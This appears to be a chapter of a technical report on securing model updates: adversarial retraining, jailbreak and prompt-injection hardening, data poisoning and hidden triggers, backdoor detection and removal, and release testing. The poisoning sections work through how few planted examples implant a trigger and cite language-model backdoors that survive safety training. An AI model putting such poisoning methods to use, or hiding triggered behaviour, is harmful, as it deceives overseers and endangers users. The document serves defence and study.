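When a network trains on new data, it can lose much of what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) groups the remedies into methods that replay earlier examples, methods that add components to the network, and methods that penalise changes to important weights or outputs. All of them involve a trade-off, since a model that preserves too much of its old behaviour becomes too rigid to learn new attacks.

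Replay is especially suitable for security updates because a developer who still has the training images and knows how an old attack works can generate fresh examples of it against the current model. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, one form of replay used a single attack for each batch of images and more often chose attacks that caused more errors. A more thorough form tried every known attack on each image and trained on the worst.

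The table compares the methods after all four attacks. The third column counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all four.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack | Total training, hours | Last update, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the newest attack | 90.41% | 2.49% | 16.14 | 3.11 |
| Same, with the penalty | 90.45% | 19.20% | 27.91 | 4.24 |
| Fine-tuning with replay, one attack per batch | 86.64% | 29.44% | 15.69 | 2.34 |
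| Same, with the penalty | 87.62% | 34.92% | 26.86 | 3.35 |
| Fine-tuning with replay, worst attack per image | 83.64% | 36.02% | 26.75 | 8.45 |
| From scratch, random attack per batch | 86.32% | 30.76% | 13.15 | 13.15 |
| From scratch, worst attack per image | 84.30% | 37.44% | 61.09 | 61.09 |

Replay made more difference than the penalty. Using both took 26.86 hours in all, compared with 61.09 for the most thorough retraining from scratch. But 17.17 of the 26.86 hours went into the initial training, before any new attack appeared. The last column matters more for the exposure window, and there the comparison is 3.35 hours against 61.09.

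The penalty wasn't essential to this result. Thorough replay without it took almost the same total time and was slightly more robust, although its last update took longer and its clean accuracy was four points lower. Retraining from scratch with a random attack for each batch took only 13.15 hours, but a developer would have to repeat it after every new attack. Dai and colleagues estimate that the whole sequence would take about 44 hours this way, compared with about 17 for fine-tuning.

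These times are rough. The paper gives both 17.17 and 11.15 hours for what appears to be the same initial training, and its time for retraining from scratch includes only the hours up to the best version of the model.

None of the models is robust in absolute terms. Even the best model gets more than 60% of images wrong if the attacker can choose among the four attacks, so it would exceed the 20% limit used earlier to illustrate the formal goal for updates.

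Fine-tuning did worse on the other two sets of images. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the worst attack was 10.57% with the faster form of replay, 8.11% after adding the penalty, and 18.74% with the most thorough retraining from scratch. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 36.31%, 42.62% and 55.31%.

The order of the attacks also matters. When the ImageNette model was trained first against the attack that limits the change to each pixel, replay with the penalty reached 51.95%, close to retraining from scratch. Developers can't control which attack appears next, but before release they can try starting with different known attacks.

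Fine-tuning is therefore best suited to a quick update. If the model remains in use for long, the developer can retrain it from scratch while the fine-tuned version is running, and release the retrained version if it does better in testing.

### Adding components or protecting old weights

Replay requires the developer to keep training images, which may not be possible if they contain personal data. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, avoid storing the images by attaching a shared set of small trainable modules to a general image-recognition network, which they leave unchanged. For each new attack they add a router, a single layer that chooses which modules process an image and how much each contributes.

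During deployment, nobody knows whether an image contains an attack, or which one, so a separate network selects the router. To train this selector, the developer stores only the average and spread of the image features for each old attack. The method adds about 58,000 trainable parameters, compared with 83 million for SSEAT, a replay method.

After training on five attacks in turn, the routed system classified 67% to 70% of ImageNet images correctly under each attack, compared with 57% to 59% for SSEAT. Its results are surprisingly good because they are within three points of its clean accuracy, even though several attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The robust models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 46.7% on ImageNet with changes half as large.

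Weak testing is a likely explanation for the routed system's advantage over SSEAT. An attacker who knows the design could alter an image so that the selector chooses the wrong router, but the paper's main comparisons include no attack on the selector. The advantage also shrinks when the attacks differ more from one another. Against the worst of three attacks that use different distance measures, the routed system scored 38.21% and SSEAT 36.94%.

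In *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) use a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the classifier's weights for each task from a short list of numbers. While the hypernetwork learns a new task, the training algorithm penalises changes to the weights the hypernetwork would generate for earlier tasks. This protects those weights without requiring the developer to keep old data.

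On a set of photographs divided into successive tasks, SHIELD averaged 56.22% accuracy under a strong standard attack, compared with 32.1% for the best earlier method. But after training on later tasks, its accuracy on unaltered images from earlier tasks fell by an average of 16 points, compared with 5 points for the earlier method.

SHIELD is also designed to learn new classification tasks rather than new attacks on the same task. In the main experiments, the researchers told it which task each image belonged to, but an operator can't tell a deployed model which attack it is facing. Krukowski and colleagues cite evidence that one way of restricting weight changes made a model easier to attack.

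Replay is the best-supported approach for developers who can keep the training images. The other two approaches need testing against attackers who know how they work.

### Retraining language models

An attacker altering text has to search through whole words or word fragments, because text can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. Nasr and colleagues found that automated searches of this kind are slow and take a lot of computation. Generating a new attack for every training example at every step is therefore much harder for a language model than for an image classifier. A more practical approach is to train on a collection of attacks and add to it between rounds.

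The developer begins with attacks that worked and writes variants of them, often with the help of another language model. The developer then pairs each attack with an example of the right response, which for a jailbreak is usually a refusal. If the attack is a prompt injection hidden in an email, the right response is to finish the user's task and ignore the planted instruction. Fine-tuning on these examples adjusts the weights to make such responses more likely.

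The training data also needs ordinary requests, including harmless ones that look like attacks. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse anything that contains certain words. After fine-tuning, people or automated tools attack the new version, and the attacks that still work go into the training data for the next round.

A single family of attacks accounted for most of the successes in *CounterSteer*, so retraining a model against one family might stop most of the attacks known at the time. But participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues kept finding new attacks, so a low success rate for the attacks used in training is weak evidence that the model will resist new variants.

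A developer can test a fix by leaving whole families of attacks out of the training and then trying them on the new version. Suppose retraining lowers the attacks' success rate from 60% to 5% for the families it covered, but only to 50% for the others. The model has learned to recognise particular kinds of attack and is still vulnerable to most others. Holding back a random tenth of all the attacks could hide this, because the test would contain close copies of the training examples.

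Later training can also undo a defence. *MetaDefense* (2025) tested this on a small language model by simulating an attacker who fine-tunes the model to weaken its safeguards. With five earlier defences, 54–65% of attacks succeeded after 20 epochs of the attacker's training and 69–75% after 100. Without any special defence, the rate rose from 41% to 74%, so the five defences gave no useful protection in this test.

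The paper's own method, which acts both before and during answer generation, kept the rate below 2.5% throughout. Its designers tested it on one model and one type of attack, so it needs independent testing. An ordinary customer's fine-tuning may do less damage than an attacker's, but a customer who adapts a hardened model should still retest it.

### What certified defences add

A certified defence relies on a mathematical proof instead of testing. The proof shows that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's decision on a given input. It covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within the limit, so the model doesn't need an update when one is discovered.

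Krukowski and colleagues use a method called interval bound propagation. It replaces each input number with the range of values an attacker could give it, and then calculates the resulting range at every layer. For a layer with weights W and constants b,

new centre = W × old centre + b

new radius = |W| × old radius

where |W| means the weights without their minus signs. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 0.5 and 0.4, which an attacker can change by up to 0.1, and weights of 2 and −1. With b = 0, the centre of the output is 2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the output must lie between 0.3 and 0.9. At the last layer, the decision is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class.

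The ranges can be much wider than necessary. If two parts of a layer both output x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0. But the method treats the two copies as independent, so if x can vary by 0.1 in either direction, it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These excesses add up over many layers, and the method may fail to certify decisions that no attacker could change.

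Training a model to have narrow ranges usually makes it much less accurate. A certified CIFAR-10 model from 2020 on RobustBench classifies 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, and is provably correct on 32.24% for changes of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained model withstands the known attacks on more than twice that share of images, but without proof that it would withstand others.

Many attackers can also make changes much larger than the limit of 8/255. A certificate for changes up to this limit doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, a large shift in colour, or instructions planted in a language model's input. It doesn't cover the spatial attack either, since moving an edge by a single pixel can turn a dark pixel into a bright one.

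An operator can use a certificate without seeing the original image. If every image within ε of the received one would get the same answer, an attacker who changed the image by at most ε can't have changed the answer. The answer may still be wrong, because the model might have been wrong about the original too.

A certificate applies only to the version of the model it was calculated for. According to Krukowski and colleagues, it can be kept after an update if no score changes by more than half the certified margin. This margin is the gap between the correct class's lowest possible score and the highest possible score of any other class. With a margin of 0.8, for example, each score could move by up to 0.4.

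To be safe, a developer should apply this condition to the highest and lowest possible scores as well as to the scores of the unaltered image, because a new version can give an image the same scores as before and still be easier to fool with a slightly altered copy. Recalculating the certificates is simpler and takes only about two passes through the network for each image.

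## Poisoned retraining data and hidden triggers

Every retraining method in the previous section relies on sound training data. After release, much of the new data comes from people who use the system, and some of them may be attackers. An attacker who can't access a model's weights can still change them by supplying examples that the developer uses to retrain it.

### From a submitted photograph to a changed decision

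A training example consists of an input and a label. Attackers supply inputs by using the system. They can influence labels by sending in false corrections, rating a chatbot's replies dishonestly, or making a fraudulent claim that gets recorded as genuine. A security update can add to the risk because the developer is then deliberately collecting suspicious inputs.

Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020), in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, give the example of a few extra pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled as a speed limit sign. Suppose a company retrains its sign classifier on photographs and corrections from drivers:

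1. An attacker submits 11 such photographs and reports that the right answer is "speed limit".
2. A hurried reviewer accepts the corrections. The photographs enter the training set along with 550 ordinary stop signs.
3. The company fine-tunes the model, passing through the data five times.
4. The new version recognises plain stop signs as before, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign.

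A model with only two features shows what happens in step 3. It adds up the weights of the features in the picture and converts the sum to a probability of "speed limit" with the logistic function. The red octagon starts with a weight of −4 and the yellow square with 0, so any stop sign has a 1.8% probability of being a speed limit sign. After each example, the training algorithm changes the weight of every feature present by

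0.1 × (label − probability)

where the label is 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "stop".

The first poisoned photograph raises the weights for the octagon and the yellow square by about 0.098 each. Each ordinary stop sign lowers the octagon's weight by about 0.002, so the 50 ordinary signs for every poisoned photograph cancel most of the octagon's increase. No ordinary example contains a yellow square, so nothing lowers the square's weight.

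After five passes, the square's weight is about 4.3 and the octagon's about −4.3, which is enough to change the decision when both are present. The probability of "speed limit" for a plain stop sign has fallen to 1.3%, so the poisoned model is slightly better at ordinary stop signs than the old one.

A careful reviewer would catch these labels, but some poisoned examples have labels that look right. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites *Poison Frogs!*, an experiment that poisoned an image classifier using training images that didn't look suspicious individually.

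### How few examples are enough

Researchers used to describe poison as a share of the training data, which suggested that a large dataset protects a model by diluting the poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

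Models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to a typical update. They trained an existing language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

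These results don't establish 250 poisoned documents as a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive realistic safety training afterwards. Other behaviours can require much more poisoned data. According to Reese and colleagues, to plant a trigger that unlocks any forbidden answer, an attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the human feedback used in training.

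Poisoned data can also do harm without a trigger. Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding false medical information. NYU Langone, the New York medical centre that ran the experiment, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 2025 review, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8%. Even 0.001% of a training set of 100 billion word fragments would be a million fragments, or about 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

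*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 41 earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health-care model, whatever the size of its dataset. The range comes from other researchers' experiments, and attacks with 100 documents have failed, so the lower end isn't always enough. The paper's eight attacks on hospital systems are hypothetical, as is its opening case, in which 250 poisoned images among a million cause a radiology model to miss early lung cancers. The paper estimates that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months.

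An outsider can take months to supply a few hundred poisoned examples to a small system. If the system decides 400 cases a day and attackers manipulate 0.5% of them, they need 125 days to submit 250 examples, even if every one enters the training data. An insider who can add records directly doesn't have this limit.

### Poison that blocks a later update

Poisoned data in one update can also stop a model from learning from the next one. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, studied models that learn new classes in successive rounds. In the simplest of their six attacks, the attacker gives one round's images a label that belongs to a later round. For example, the model learns to label handwritten 2s as "9" before it has seen any real 9s. The correctly labelled 9s then conflict with what the model has learned, and the methods that protect old knowledge can make this error harder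 to correct.

Kluss and Bunzel ran more than 4,480 simulations of six attacks on three continual-learning methods, using two sets of small images. They found all three methods strongly vulnerable, and some attacks also made the model forget earlier classes. The attacker must know at least one round's data and one label from another round, and four of the attacks also require the model or a good copy of it. They give the example of a cancer detector that can't learn to recognise a newly discovered cancer, but they didn't test this.

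The attacked methods replay stored examples or add components to the network, like some of those in the previous section. If the stored examples include poisoned ones, replay keeps training the network on them. The experiments added new classes rather than new defences, so it is unknown whether an attacker could block a security fix this way. If an attacker could, tests of the poisoned network might not reveal the problem, because the harm would appear only after the next update.

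### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer who suspects that some training data is poisoned may try to repair the model by adding good data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that this can create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not.

Researchers told a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without being told to answer in German. After training on the mixture, the model responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

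Extra training doesn't explain the difference. The model still gave no German answers when trained on only the poisoned lists for as many steps as on the mixture. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of its answers were in German.

The effect also occurs in image classifiers, where adding clean data can extend a backdoor to classes it hardly affected before. Clarke and colleagues labelled 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as 7s and put a white patch in the corner of each. When they put the patch on 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which they had never poisoned, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7s. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. The backdoor nearly always worked on patched digits from 0 to 4, with or without the clean data.

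The stop-sign example suggests why. If the training set contained only the poisoned photographs, the weights of the octagon and the square would rise together, and the decision would change once each had risen by 2. Including ordinary stop signs holds the octagon's weight down, so the square's weight has to rise to about 4.3. A yellow square on any other sign would therefore have more than twice the effect it would have had after training on the poisoned photographs alone.

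Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. Let n_p be the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The share of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists change, as if the data included *a* extra examples with only the task and *c* with only the trigger, all without the planted behaviour. The researchers chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises *L* to about 76%, but if the clean examples are unrelated to the task (*q* = 0), *L* stays at about 3%.

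The experiments mostly agree with the formula. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the model gave no German answers. But the formula doesn't explain why a large enough amount of poison sometimes works without any clean data. Apart from the digit classifier, the evidence comes from two small language models, and in nearly all the experiments the researchers trained only a small set of added weights.

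When Souly and colleagues continued training backdoored models on clean text alone, the backdoors slowly weakened, at rates that depended on how they had been planted. These models had already learned the backdoors and no longer saw any poison, whereas the danger from clean data that Clarke and colleagues identified arises when a model trains on clean and poisoned examples together.

Replay creates this kind of mixture. A new batch can therefore seem harmless when a developer trains a test model on it alone, yet plant a backdoor in the real update. Developers should test the complete mixture they intend to use. If they find poison, they should remove it instead of trying to dilute it.

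According to the formula, correctly labelled examples that contain the trigger should help, because they have the same effect as a larger c, but the developer has to know the trigger to make them. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify the source, such as templates or tags, before mixing data from several sources. They haven't tested this.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

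Ordinary test cases rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. If one test image in 10,000 carries the trigger, a test set of 5,000 images has about a 39% chance of containing at least one. Even if the model gets every such image wrong, measured accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points on average, too little to notice.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning in three experiments. The fine-tuned models in the study by Souly and colleagues did about as well on standard language benchmarks as models trained without poison. They also behaved normally when a phrase resembled the trigger without matching it, so testers can't expect a near guess to reveal the backdoor. NYU Langone reports that popular benchmarks failed to identify the models poisoned with medical misinformation. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes models whose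 recommendations on drugs, vaccines and tests changed after poisoned fine-tuning, while their scores on medical benchmarks stayed level.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^20 five-word phrases. The trigger can also be an object that would normally appear in the scene. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency, gives the example of a model that treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

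Checking what a model produces can detect poisoning better than measuring its accuracy. The NYU Langone researchers compared a model's medical statements with a database of known relationships between diseases, drugs and treatments. In a simulation, this caught 91.9% of the malicious content from poisoned models. The method requires a reliable database, which many fields don't have.

### Records, quarantine and limits on each source

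Keeping poison out of the training data is easier than finding it in the weights. Developers can start by recording where each example's input came from, who supplied the label, when the input and label arrived, and which versions of the model trained on them. If one example is later found to be poisoned, developers can use these records to find others from the same source and every version they may have affected. Inspecting the content can't replace these records, since the number lists that taught a model to answer in German looked like any others.

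Quarantine means holding new data back for a set period before training on it, so that monitoring and outside reports have time to expose an attacker. A short quarantine misses slow attacks. If Abtahi and colleagues are right that detection takes 6 to 12 months, most poisoned data would clear a 30-day quarantine before anyone noticed it. The same problem arises when true outcomes arrive only after the quarantine ends.

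A long quarantine does not have to delay security fixes, because developers who can reproduce an attack can train against it using images they already trust. They can study the attacker's submission to understand the attack without adding that submission to the training set.

Developers can also limit how many examples any one source contributes. Souly and colleagues' results suggest setting this limit as a fixed number rather than a percentage. In a training set of 100,000 examples, a limit of 1% per source would allow 1,000 poisoned examples, four times as many as the 250 documents in their experiments. With a limit of 10 examples, an attacker who needs 250 would have to control 25 sources. Attackers can open extra accounts, so the limit works best when accounts are hard to obtain or the developer can identify accounts controlled by the same attacker.

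When several organisations train a shared model, each may send the developer changes to the weights instead of its data. The developer can limit the effect of any one participant by the way it combines these changes, for example by taking their median. Suppose five hospitals propose to change a weight by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 5.0. The average is 1.12, but the median is 0.2. However, the median would also ignore a hospital whose patients really are different.

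Support for these measures comes mainly from reasoning. Abtahi and colleagues assess provenance tracking and robust ways of combining updates, but they ran no experiments. They also propose comparing a new version of a model with two earlier ones and having specialists review the cases where the versions give different results. They describe this method as unvalidated, and it can reveal a backdoor only if some of the cases compared contain the trigger.

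### Searching a model for triggers

If a model may already have been trained on poisoned data, the developer has to examine the model itself. The largest test of methods for detecting backdoors this way is TrojAI, an IARPA programme that began in 2020. Its test teams trained many models, planted backdoors in some, and asked research groups to identify which ones. The groups submitted software that ran on models they had not seen.

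Two approaches emerged. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when clean and poisoned examples of the same kind are available for comparison. Trigger inversion, which was arguably the more successful approach, tries to reconstruct the trigger. In an image classifier, it searches for one small pattern t that pushes many different images into a class k:

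minimise over t: average over images x of L(k, f(x with t added)) + λ × size of t

The search resembles an evasion attack, except that the same change has to work on every image. The number λ sets how strongly the search favours small patterns. The developer repeats the search for each class. If an unusually small pattern works for one class, the model may have a backdoor.

The table shows the best results for trigger inversion in selected TrojAI rounds. The score is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

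| What the models did | Year | Best score in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Classified images | 2020–2021 | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 |
| Judged the sentiment of a text | 2021 | 0.95, 0.94 |
| Located objects in images | 2022–2023 | 0.96, 0.93 |
| Played a simple game | 2023 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Identified attackers' network traffic | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Generated text | 2024 | 1.00 |

BAIT, one of the detectors with a perfect score on language models, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. If a model has learned a fixed malicious sentence, the first word or two make the rest unusually likely. BAIT tries each word fragment in the vocabulary as a starting point and follows the most likely continuations. In the BAIT paper's wider tests, it scored 0.98 on average, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods. Because it relies on a fixed sentence, it seems less suited to a backdoor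 that makes a model comply with whatever the user asks.

The perfect scores also depend on strong triggers. In that round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The test teams later ran four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 language models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result was close to guessing. A similar test on question-answering models was more encouraging, with a median drop of less than 0.05. Weak triggers still matter because an attacker who can try one many times may not need it to work reliably.

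Detectors also tend to be specialised. Several that did well in one image-classification round did poorly in the next, although some teams improved as the programme continued. NIST, which ran the tests, cautions that the scores apply only to the dataset used and don't measure a detector's general quality. The programme also left out models with more than about seven billion weights. Reese and colleagues still regard large language models as an unsolved problem.

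Detectors can also raise false alarms. Ordinary training can teach a model shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and these can look like planted triggers. Poisoned models are also much rarer in practice than in these tests, where about half of the models in some datasets had backdoors. Most alarms would therefore be false, as with rare attacks on a model in use. If one model in 100 is poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of poisoned models but also flags 10% of clean ones, only about 8% of the models it flags would be poisoned.

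### Removing a backdoor

Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor because they respond strongly to the trigger but hardly at all to ordinary inputs. Deleting them should do little harm, but in practice they may also contribute to ordinary decisions. Fine-pruning adds a brief round of retraining on clean data to recover lost accuracy.

TrojAI measured repairs with a fidelity score that combines the reduction in attack success with the accuracy that remains:

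fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

For a model that never had a backdoor, only the accuracy ratio counts, so a repair that makes the model less accurate scores lower. The table compares a simple form of pruning with two versions of a method by the research institute SRI, all applied to image classifiers.

| Repair | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of poisoned models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
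|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| SRI, rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| SRI, correcting the network's activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues give the last fidelity score as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another, but the other figures in the row are consistent with 0.94. Pruning did badly by any measure. A developer who pruned a clean model as a precaution would end up with one that gets about half of ordinary cases wrong.

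The SRI method works more like an input filter than a repair, because the backdoor stays in the weights. It compares the network's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images, then rejects the image or corrects the activity. SRI trained the method on 288 classifiers, half of them poisoned, and few developers have such a collection. The reference images also need protection, since in a separate test, including five poisoned images among the 300 raised attack success from 17.8% to 25.7%.

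Another option is distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the old one on clean inputs. Reese told AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, that training a smaller model from a larger one was a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers. A method called selective amnesia trains the model on random labels until it loses both its original task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of clean examples. Its designers report that it outperformed earlier methods on images and text.

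Recent results in removing backdoors remain uneven. The winning team in the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a backdoor-removal competition, scored 90.98 out of 100 overall but only 76.21 on one of the six tasks. The score is the geometric mean of usefulness and removal. If the models on that task had stayed fully useful, their removal score would have been only about 58.

Adversarial training does not reliably remove backdoors. Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment with language models trained to switch to harmful behaviour when a trigger appeared. The backdoors survived standard safety training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the harmful behaviour harder to detect.

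### Retraining from a trusted version

The most dependable repair is to restore a version of the model from before the poisoned data was added and repeat the later updates without the suspect data. The developer can do this without knowing the trigger, but needs the old weights, the later training data, and provenance records that show when the poisoned data entered.

Suppose a developer unknowingly trains version 5 of a model on an attacker's examples in April, and someone discovers them in September, when version 9 is in use. Versions 5 to 9 are all suspect, because each one started from the weights of the version before. The developer goes back to version 4 and repeats the five updates without any data from the attacker's source. Deleting the examples and fine-tuning version 9 again would leave their effect in the weights.

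Returning to an earlier model also reopens weaknesses that later updates had fixed, so the operator may need an input filter or human review until the new version is ready. Signed releases and a tested rollback procedure make the switch faster.

If the developer can't tell when the poison arrived, it has to go back to an earlier version and lose more legitimate training. Going back also fails if the poison was in a public base model from the beginning, because the developer has no clean version of its own. It then has to start again from a different base model.

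## Checking and releasing the new version

Fine-tuning a model on a new attack or rebuilding it from a trusted version produces a different network. The new network may do better on average but still fail on cases the old one handled, so the developer has to compare the two case by case before release.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate on m test cases as

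NF rate = (number of cases with ŷ_old(x) = y and ŷ_new(x) ≠ y) / m

In a malware detector, for example, a negative flip occurs when the new version lets through a virus that the old one blocked. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when an update adds new classes.

Angioni and colleagues extended the idea to attacks. A robustness negative flip is a case on which the old version withstood attack and the new version does not:

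RNF rate = (number of cases with ŷ_old(x′) = y and ŷ_new(x″) ≠ y) / m

Here x′ is the most damaging alteration the tester can find against the old version, and x″ the most damaging one against the new version. The tester has to attack each version separately, because replaying the old version's adversarial examples would miss weaknesses that only the new version has.

Suppose a tester attacks both versions on 2,000 cases, and robust accuracy rises from 60% to 65%:

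| | New version withstands | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version withstands | 1,120 | 80 | 1,200 |
| Old version fails | 180 | 620 | 800 |
| Total | 1,300 | 700 | 2,000 |

The update protects 180 cases and exposes 80, so the RNF rate is 80 / 2,000 = 4%. Whether this rate is acceptable depends on which 80 cases the update exposes. If they all come from one type of camera, every site with that camera may be worse off after the update.

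*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) uses a similar measure for language models, the share of previously refused prompts that the changed model answers. This measure divides by the cases the old version handled correctly instead of by all cases. In the example, this would give 80 / 1,200 = 6.7%, so two reports on the same update can give different rates just because they use different denominators.

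### Training against robustness negative flips

Angioni and colleagues took seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and compared every pair on 2,000 test images. When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, roughly 2% to 6% of the images became vulnerable.

To reduce this, they developed robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT). It starts from the more robust replacement, f_src, and fine-tunes it with the following objective:

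minimise over f: average over all cases of max over allowed x′ of [ γ·L(y, f(x′)) + α·D(f(x′), f_src(x′)) + β·c(x′)·D(f(x′), f_old(x′)) ]

D is half the squared distance between two sets of scores, and c(x′) is 1 if the old version gets x′ right and 0 otherwise. The three weights add up to 1. The γ term is ordinary adversarial training, and the α term keeps the model close to the replacement it started from. The β term penalises differences from the old version only on altered images that the old version got right.

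The table shows the results for one update. The second method comes from *Positive-Congruent Training* and preserves the old version's correct answers only on unaltered images. The third applies the same idea to altered images.

| Method | Errors on unaltered images | Negative flips | Errors under attack | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model without more training | 12.89% | 3.34% | 40.65% | 6.30% |
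| Protecting clean accuracy only | 6.77% | 1.20% | 66.10% | 26.10% |
| Protecting answers on altered images | 9.80% | 2.10% | 47.55% | 10.95% |
| RCAT | 11.25% | 2.30% | 40.45% | 6.00% |

RCAT's gain was modest. On 2,000 images, a fall in the RNF rate from 6.30% to 6.00% means 120 newly vulnerable images instead of 126. Across ten updates, RCAT lowered the rate by 0.18 percentage points on average, but in three of them it did worse than simply replacing the model.

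The method that protected only clean accuracy is a more useful warning. It nearly halved the errors on unaltered images and cut negative flips by almost two thirds, so a developer who tested only those images would have chosen it. But it also exposed to attack 522 images that the old version had protected.

### Regression suites

A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that a developer runs on every new version. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes one for text classifiers. The tool makes small changes to test sentences, such as typing errors or extra spaces, and stores the changed sentences in a file with a cryptographic hash. It also stores the old version's answers. It then compares each new version with the old one on sentences that both classify correctly in their original form, and it can block the release automatically.

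In a trial with three successive updates, the tool found 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. One update raised accuracy on a reasoning task from 46.5% to 72.6%. But on the 7,513 sentences that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed the same after the tool added spaces fell from 69.1% to 44.7%. These edits were harmless, so a security suite also needs to test known attacks, including those that earlier updates stopped.

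A test suite is useful for comparisons only while it stays the same. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.57 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 points in an earlier release. The two releases used different models, prompts, attacks and evaluators, so the difference isn't direct evidence that models have become safer. A developer who adds attacks to a suite therefore has to run the old version of the network on the new suite as well.

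Old attacks also become less informative when the model changes. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small language models and tried 91 jailbreak templates on them. When two models differed only in the order of their later training examples, the same template worked best on both in 67% of pairs. For models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, this fell to 27%. Most old attacks still worked, since the prompts that were most effective on one model were only about 7% less effective on another. But after a change of base model, the most dangerous attack will probably be different.

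### Compressed and distilled versions

Developers often make a model smaller before release by pruning it, distilling it, or quantizing it (storing its weights with fewer bits). Each method produces a new version that needs its own security tests.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested compressed copies of six language models with up to about 7 billion weights. In 7 of the 11 copies made with two common 4-bit methods, text quality fell by less than 2 points or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A developer who checked only text quality would have approved all seven.

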